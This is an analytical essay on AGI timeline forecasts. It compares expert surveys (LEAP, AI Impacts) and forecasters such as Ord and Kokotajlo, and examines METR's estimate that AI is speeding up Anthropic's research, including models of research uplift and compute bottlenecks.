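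That forecast is now out of date, since Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved much of their probability into 2027, but the disagreement persists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show that this automation will lead to AI that beats experts at everything. A wide distribution therefore still seems right, though probably with more weight on the next two years than Ord gave them in March.

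Ord thinks governments do far too little to hedge against early AGI. A minister who hears that experts are unsure may feel free to choose the most convenient date, which Ord compares to ignoring a volcano. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on an early date and neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organization or rising to a senior job in government.

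Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to a real effect on readers. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Even a project that lost half its value would be worth doing if it were otherwise ten times as good as the alternative. But working on AI safety now has an added advantage, because fewer people are doing it than probably will be later. Considering both effects, Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

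Long timelines also favor plans that don't depend on today's politics or companies. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, and China will have had 13 years to develop its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Ord therefore warns against compromising one's principles to please whoever is in charge now. He doesn't think each person has to prepare for every plausible date, as long as somebody is preparing for each one.

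One commenter on *Broad Timelines* at the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with the wide distribution but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. The commenter argued that early AGI would be more dangerous, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AGI comes later. A LessWrong commenter doubted the last point because some people have used the belief that AGI is near to justify building more powerful AI themselves. Whether work remains useful probably depends on the kind of work. A method for detecting deception by AI systems could still be useful in 2035, while an informal agreement with the current administration might be worthless by then.

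### Acting on a near date

The AI Futures Project draws much more urgent conclusions from its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they believe that companies are not on track to align such a system and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. They therefore call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

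In his Senate testimony, given before these latest forecasts, Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a change in how AI companies use their computing power. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of theirs for AI research and development. Cutting that share to 10%, for example, would slow the automation of research and leave more computing power for safety work and for customers.

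*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) gives career advice based on a short timeline. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety should switch to work that could bring about a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months, mainly by persuading AI companies or lobbying California's government.

Ord's median is about a decade later, yet he too wants a moratorium on superintelligence and an agreement between the United States and China. The difference in timelines affects how they would pursue these goals more than the goals themselves. Jurkovic emphasizes companies and a single state because they might act within a year. Ord expects an international agreement to become easier as the dangers become more visible, which helps only if there is time to wait.

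Kokotajlo and Erdil give different odds, but both want a realistic plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty, though Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. People who give different odds can prepare together, but they may disagree about when to take the steps that require the most sacrifice.

### The costs of a wrong date

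People who act on a date that turns out to be too early can lose credibility. Ord observes that most people hear a named year as the point at which they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027* because so many people heard of it as a precise prediction. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter thought it should have used a year between 2028 and 2030. A co-author explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

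A forecast can lose public trust even if it misses by only a year or two. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, later revised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That would be a fairly small error for a forecast of this kind, but someone who had expected superintelligence in 2027 might ignore the next warning.

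Saying nothing until the evidence is conclusive is worse if that evidence comes too late to act on. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This message is less memorable than a single year, but an uneventful 2027 wouldn't discredit it.

Plans need the same flexibility. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it relies on superintelligence arriving after 2027, or if it has no fallback should 2027 pass without it. Someone who gives up a degree to campaign for a pause next year may have less to contribute in 2035. Politicians who support a pause because they expect superintelligence within months might also withdraw their support if it doesn't arrive by then.

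Governments can test a policy against several futures to find its weaknesses. CFG's *The future of AI* offers five scenarios for this purpose, ranging from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. If a policy helps in only one scenario, a government needs to know how likely that scenario is to decide how much to spend on the policy.

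## Whether the experts are answering the same question

Recent estimates of when AGI will arrive run from 2027 to 2050, and few share a definition of AGI. The table lists some of the best known. Two of its sources are surveys. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 volunteers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the volunteers' median date.

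| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI (assuming no deliberate slowdown) | 2027 |
| AI Digest volunteers | November 2024 to January 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | AI could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
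| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | AI can automate all work | 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AI on sale outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost (assuming this happens before 2100) | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Same as for LEAP superforecasters | 2050 |

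Only the two LEAP groups answered the same question. The AI Futures Project's milestone concerns a single profession, while Erdil's covers every job, including physical ones. Mowshowitz notes that people also use "timelines" for the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. A shared definition would remove some of the spread in estimates, but the surveys suggest that much of it would remain.

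### What LEAP asked

When the Institute launched LEAP in June 2025, the panel had 119 experts on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of the industry members, about 6% of all the experts, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The "median expert" therefore represents well-informed professionals in general more than the people who build the most advanced systems.

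The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in LEAP's eighth survey. The survey's definition is strict in one way, because AI has to meet the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants wouldn't count if it still did worse than good psychotherapists. The definition is lenient in other ways. AI can fall short on 10% of the tasks in each occupation, and it only has to beat people's performance in 2025, so workers who improve with AI's help don't raise the standard.

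A footnote in the Institute's summary defines the milestone differently, as a commercial system that outperforms the best human at nearly all non-physical work. Outperforming the best human is much harder than outperforming the 90th percentile, so quoting the result with the footnote's definition makes the experts seem more optimistic than they were.

The question also had an unusual form, asking panelists for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happens. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by three years of argument about whether it has arrived, should therefore answer 2038.

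The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming that it arrives by then, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives a rough overall chance:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

If the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly, the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, so their median of 2047 implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

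These products are only rough estimates, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of answers to separate questions, and the person who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other. The following invented panel of three illustrates this.

| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
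| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 20%. This shortcut is more accurate if the people most confident that AGI will arrive this century also expect it soonest, which seems likely. For example, if B and C swapped their answers in the second column, the median overall chance would also be 40%.

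The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports a median time of 44 minutes to complete a whole survey. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his own forecasts for it "formal (if rushed)".

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A larger survey shows how much a single word in the question can matter. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

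An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But in the combined forecasts, the chance that AI can do every task reaches 50% in 2047, while the chance that it can do every occupation doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

Part of the explanation is that different people answered the two questions, so nobody noticed an inconsistency and corrected it. The words "task" and "occupation" probably also bring different things to mind. A task sounds like something with a clear beginning and end, such as writing a summary or assembling a shelf, while an occupation suggests a nurse or a judge, with responsibilities, relationships and years of experience. Respondents may doubt that a list of tasks captures all of that.

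Some respondents may also have thought about when machines would actually replace workers. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines could be built. If specialists studying the survey can read deployment into the definition, researchers filling in a questionnaire could easily have done the same.

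Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argued that nobody can take both answers at face value. People still often quote only one. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, for example, cited only 2116 as evidence that AI experts are much more conservative than company leaders. Someone arguing the opposite could cite 2047 from the same survey.

The wording mattered much less for early dates. The researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years. Someone preparing for possible early AGI would therefore reach fairly similar conclusions from either question. The late dates were also unstable. Sarma and colleagues point out that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. A 48-year shift between surveys one year apart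 suggests that respondents had no firm opinion about when all occupations would be automated.

Even with the same definition, the form of the question affects the estimate. AI Impacts asked some people for the chance that AI would reach a milestone by a given year, and others for the year by which the chance would reach a given level. According to Sarma and colleagues, such choices can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years. Estimates of very small probabilities can shift far more. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute study of extinction risk, the median answer was 5% when people responded with a percentage. When they responded with odds of "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million.

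The way analysts combine the answers adds more uncertainty. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gave only a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgment. For example, if three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%.

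AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves, whereas LEAP reports medians. Averaging gives more influence to a minority with very early dates, which may help explain why AI Impacts reports an earlier date for a harder milestone. The researchers it surveyed gave high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical tasks and allows no exceptions, a 50% chance by 2047. LEAP's experts answered more than two years later, after a period of rapid progress, yet their overall chance of an easier milestone reaches 50% only around 2057.

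Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. In the discussion of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter worried that researchers who aren't concerned about AI's risks were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. The low response rate makes the survey's large size less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the sample is biased.

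AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with over 1,000 researchers and published the results in 2026. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By his account, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Survey results can be badly out of date by the time they are published, and the 2047 and 2116 figures are even older.

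In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the other survey that skeptics often cite. It asked 475 AI researchers how likely scaling up current approaches was to produce AGI, but didn't ask for a date. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely."

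The meaning of "current approaches" is also uncertain. Since early 2025, companies have made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. One researcher might call this scaling up an existing method, and another might call it the new idea that was missing. The 76% figure shows that most of these researchers doubted one route to AGI, but it can't be converted into a timeline.

### How summaries change forecasts

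Summarizing a forecast can also change what it claims. In LEAP's first survey, the Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, but the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

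Critics objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of unmistakably rapid progress, and expects 90% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. It isn't obvious whether this forecaster should enter 60%, the chance of rapid progress; 56%, the expected share of votes; or 90%, the most likely share. The Institute accepted the criticism in late 2025 and revised its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to pick the rapid scenario.

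Another complaint was that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, and rewording the result couldn't fix that. In that scenario, AI can handle roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and can resolve most customer complaints. One critic thought this was nearly AGI, while other people thought AI could already do these things. People who read the same description so differently may give the same number and mean different things by it.

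The 2026 AGI question avoids the first problem because it asks for a probability. It still depends on the panel's opinion of what counts as AGI, though its detailed definition leaves less room for interpretation.

Newspapers have changed forecasts more drastically. The headline of Voss's October 2026 article has Daniel Kokotajlo pushing AGI back to 2034, and according to the summary, he moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. But the body of the article gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. The summary also gets the starting date wrong, because 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, not his median.

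Even for superintelligence, 2034 probably wasn't Kokotajlo's own estimate. It may have come from the AI Futures Project's new model. In January, several newspapers confused the model's output with the forecasts of the project's members. A reader of the headline would have thought that a leading forecaster now expected AGI later, when his dates had been getting earlier all year.

### Who gives the answers

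The choice of respondents can shift a median by a decade or more. Half of AI Digest's volunteers expected human-level AI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical volunteer as a junior AI professional with views common in the AI safety community. People who already thought about AGI a great deal were presumably more likely to find the survey and spend time on it. The volunteers' median is a useful summary of opinion in that community, but not among AI researchers in general.

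Leaders of AI companies have a more obvious bias, because they need to impress investors and job applicants. The commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that the leaders' intelligence and ability can't outweigh incentives this strong, and that people should treat their predictions as weak evidence. That seems right for remarks in interviews, though Todd found these leaders only slightly too optimistic about recent progress. Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. That statement deserves more weight, since investors can sue a company that misleads them.

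Ordinary employees are optimistic as well. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

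There are at least three possible reasons for this gap. The staff see new models early and use them heavily, so they may know more. They may also own shares in the company or want to believe that their work matters. And people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join an AI company, so their opinion may have led them to the job. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask people before they were hired and again a year or two later. If new employees' dates became much earlier, inside information (or pressure from colleagues) would be the more likely cause.

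Among both the staff and the public, survey respondents who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. They seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about the consequences.

Academics are on average more skeptical than company researchers that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report this in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 still named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

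LEAP's early results don't show such a divide. In LEAP's first three surveys, the Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts with one another on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Both findings can be true, because most of LEAP's industry members don't work at the leading AI companies, and Field and colleagues asked specifically about AI that improves itself. Still, LEAP's results give little support to the popular explanation that timelines vary because economists are cautious and technologists are excitable.

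Academics and superforecasters may be too cautious because they can't see what is happening inside AI companies, though much of the evidence is public. Mowshowitz complains that the companies had been describing the acceleration for months, but many people revised their timelines only after METR had examined Anthropic. His complaint suggests that outsiders had the information but didn't trust its source.

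Superforecasters, who rely on public information, have changed their minds. In a 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT's release, they gave a 21% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2081. Their 2026 answers imply a chance by 2047 of about twice that 21%, though under a different definition. They are also no longer the most cautious group. When the Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. All three groups answered the same precisely worded question, so the nine-year spread must come from differences between the groups.

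### The disagreement that remains

Definitions can't explain the biggest gap in the table, between the AI Futures Project and LEAP, because the Project's forecast is earlier even though its milestone is harder. The Project's members see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The answers of LEAP's experts imply only about a 20% chance that AI will reach a lower threshold by 2039.

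Other differences between the two forecasts account for some of the gap. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, while LEAP's panelists had to allow for that possibility. LEAP also requires that a product be on sale at a limited price and that a majority of panelists agree it is AGI. Together these conditions could plausibly add several years to LEAP's forecast. LEAP's panelists also answered about five months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. If the Institute asked the same people the same question again, the change in their answers would show how much of the gap came from timing.

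Experts would probably still disagree widely if they were all answering the same question. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. In 2023, for instance, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast the same milestone, and their longest expected wait was ten times the shortest.

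How much the choice of milestone matters depends on how quickly one milestone will lead to the next, and these forecasters disagree about that. Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to AI that outperforms people at almost everything, because it would be used to build better systems. Anyone who agrees will expect most of the milestones in the table to arrive close together, so it makes little difference which one a survey asks them about. Someone who expects limits on computing power, experiments or data to hold AI research back could accept a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028 and still think that machines are decades away from being able to do every job.

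## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI can still differ by decades because they disagree about the feedback loop in which AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that AI researchers find AI useful, but forecasters disagree about how much it speeds up research as a whole and whether the effect will grow or fade.

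### How the loop works

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the loop into three stages. Better AI does more of the research labor, such as programming and planning. This added labor increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments. More research effort then produces better AI.

Each improvement in AI speeds up research on the next one, but the next one also takes more work because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. Suppose a company with a fixed stock of chips takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its AI. If each doubling makes research twice as fast but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much work, the second doubling takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the third just under 7. If each doubling instead requires three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows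 even though AI is helping more than ever.

A shortage of computing power can have the same effect. In the earlier, easier case, each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work. If AI doubles researchers' labor but research becomes only 1.4 times as fast, because experiments take as long as before, the second doubling takes nearly 13 months, and the loop slows down.

Research might speed up so much less than researchers do because part of their time goes to waiting for experiments. For example, a project might take five months of thinking and programming and five months of waiting. Doubling the researchers' speed cuts the first part to 2.5 months, so the project takes 7.5 months instead of ten and is only 1.33 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would still need five months to run the experiments.

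That example is probably too pessimistic, because researchers with more time to think can design better experiments and run fewer of them. Economists often use a less pessimistic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, that multiplies labor by computing power. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, the speedup in research is the square root of the speedup in labor, with no upper limit.

| Speedup in researchers' labor | Speedup in research if half the time is unavoidable waiting | Speedup in research under Cobb-Douglas |
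|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x |
| 10x | 1.82x | 3.16x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x |

The two formulas give nearly the same results until AI helps a lot, which is one reason this disagreement has lasted so long.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

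The public part of the estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

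In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. But the data also include models that Anthropic hasn't released, and the results from the newer ones make that argument hard to maintain.

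The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

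Epoch AI's public index fits the lower figure better. Its record score in November 2026 was about seven points above a trend of 14 points a year. If that lead built up over the preceding year, progress in that year was about 1.5 times as fast as before.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the effect. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

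Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgment, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report some disagreement within its team. But little suggests that the team wanted to find an acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR hadn't expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated either, since METR concluded that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

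### From 2x to 1.7x, and back to the researchers

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI contributed a 1.7x speedup, which matches a simple calculation. Speedups multiply, so if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed on a logarithmic scale, it contributes 2^0.8, or about 1.74x, and other causes contribute the remaining 1.15x (1.74 × 1.15 ≈ 2). Giving AI 80% of the extra speed instead would make its contribution 1.8x, so the two methods give similar results.

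The inputs matter much more. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.2x, and if progress is three times as fast, it puts it at 2.4x. The 80% is also a guess. If it were 60%, AI's contribution to a doubling would be about 1.5x.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the chance of a speedup this large below 4%. That is a reason to doubt the model, but also to suspect that the true speedup is somewhat lower than METR's central estimate.

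A 1.7x speedup in overall AI progress would require a much larger speedup for the people doing the research. To work out how much larger, Cotra measures progress by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. For the total growth rate to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they used to supply half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty in METR's estimate and uses a range of 2x to 3x. With the equal-weight Cobb-Douglas formula, the speedup in labor is the square of that, or 4x to 9x. She then raises her estimate to about 10x, because a company that works faster also uses up its easy ideas faster.

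Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is better than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

The 10x figure depends heavily on the assumption that labor and computing power matter equally. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor would have to speed up by a little under 4x if its weight in the formula were 70%, but by more than 20x if its weight were 30%. Nobody knows the right weight, so direct measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers are an important check.

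### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

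To see how such rates translate into uplift, suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. With a 23% success rate, the task takes the researcher an average of 2.81 hours, which saves 11 minutes. At 46%, it takes 2.12 hours and saves 53 minutes. The success rate doubles but the time saved rises almost fivefold, because checking takes half an hour at either rate. Uplift can therefore grow faster than the success rate, at least while that rate is fairly low. In the same example, uplift would be 1.1x at a 25% success rate and almost 2.7x at 79%.

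AI agents can succeed at more tasks without producing more research. OpenAI reported in September that agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI hadn't shown that scientific output rose by the same factor. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

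Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required at least one human intervention. People also still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Most researchers used agents sparingly, while a few ran many at once. Even inside a leading AI company, some of the possible speedup therefore depends on researchers changing their habits, and could arrive without any further improvement in the models.

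### Why surveys and experiments disagree

Anthropic's employees have reported far more uplift than controlled experiments have found. In the staff surveys that Lifland and colleagues use, reported coding uplift had risen from 1.25x to 4x by April 2026. Cotra reports that by the autumn, staff were informally claiming uplift of about 12x from the company's internal models. METR's experiment with software developers found uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x.

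METR lets developers use AI on some tasks, forbids it on others, and compares how long the tasks take. In its first study, in early 2025, experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with AI. A follow-up with newer tools began that August and, Dubach reports, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, equivalent to speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown.

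METR (2026) considers these results unreliable evidence of AI's current effect. Some developers stayed away because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

A study can miss a large speedup from AI if developers leave out tasks that AI helps with. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes five of them three times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. AI then cuts the total from 10 hours to 6.7, an uplift of 1.5x. If the developer leaves the five faster tasks out of the study, it will show no uplift.

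Self-reports, by contrast, tend to overstate the speedup. Developers in METR's first study thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them slower. In May, METR (2026) called an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and doubts about whether respondents' estimates were well calibrated.

People can also be right about speed and still overstate the benefit. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported a 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work. With AI, a researcher might build a chart tool in one hour instead of ten, but that tenfold speedup is worth little if they would never have spent ten hours on the tool.

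Measures of code volume have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x for researchers in all the standard economic models he tried. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

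Part of the gap may be real. Anthropic's employees have unreleased models, generous computing budgets and colleagues who build tools for their kind of work. Their 12x figure also dates from about a year after METR's follow-up began.

Running Cotra's calculation forwards shows how much overall acceleration each of these estimates would produce. The table assumes that labor and computing power matter equally, that algorithms previously supplied half of the growth, and that ideas don't get harder to find.

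| Estimate of uplift | Uplift | Implied speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's experiment, higher result | 1.2x | 1.05x |
| Kwa's lower bound | 2x | 1.2x |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 (coding only) | 4x | Less than 1.5x |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12x | 2.2x |

To speed up overall progress by 1.7x, AI would have to give researchers an uplift of nearly 6x across all their work, about half the uplift the staff report. METR's estimate for Anthropic is therefore plausible even if the staff exaggerate substantially. But the estimate can't be right if the real uplift is anywhere near 1.2x, unless labor matters far more than Cotra assumes.

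### The case that computing power will hold research back

Skeptics can accept the recent speedup and still argue that computing power will become the bottleneck as labor becomes cheap. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated how easily a company can replace computing power with labor in its research, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the first, labor is a good substitute. The second accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which means that a realistic experiment needs more computing power every year. In that model, labor and computing power have to grow together, and extra labor alone achieves little.

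The data end before AI contributed much to research, and up to that point both versions of the formula in the first table would have made nearly the same predictions. METR's estimate comes from a later period, when their predictions differ. If half of research time were unavoidable waiting, algorithms could improve at most twice as fast as before, but they would have to improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Davidson also concludes that the estimate rules out the strong bottleneck views he has heard from economists, because labor sped up, computing power didn't, and progress still roughly doubled.

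This conclusion is only as reliable as METR's central estimate. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and algorithms used to supply half of it, then algorithms are now improving 1.6 times as fast, which even the pessimistic formula allows. Also, METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power available for experiments.

Davidson thinks later bottlenecks were always more plausible. For example, some algorithms may only show their value at a larger scale, so researchers couldn't find them without bigger training runs. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

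Some of the acceleration may also have come from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a while, whether humans or AI did the research. Davidson counts this as slight evidence for a strong feedback loop, because it means a given amount of effort produces more progress than he had thought. It could equally be a one-time gain.

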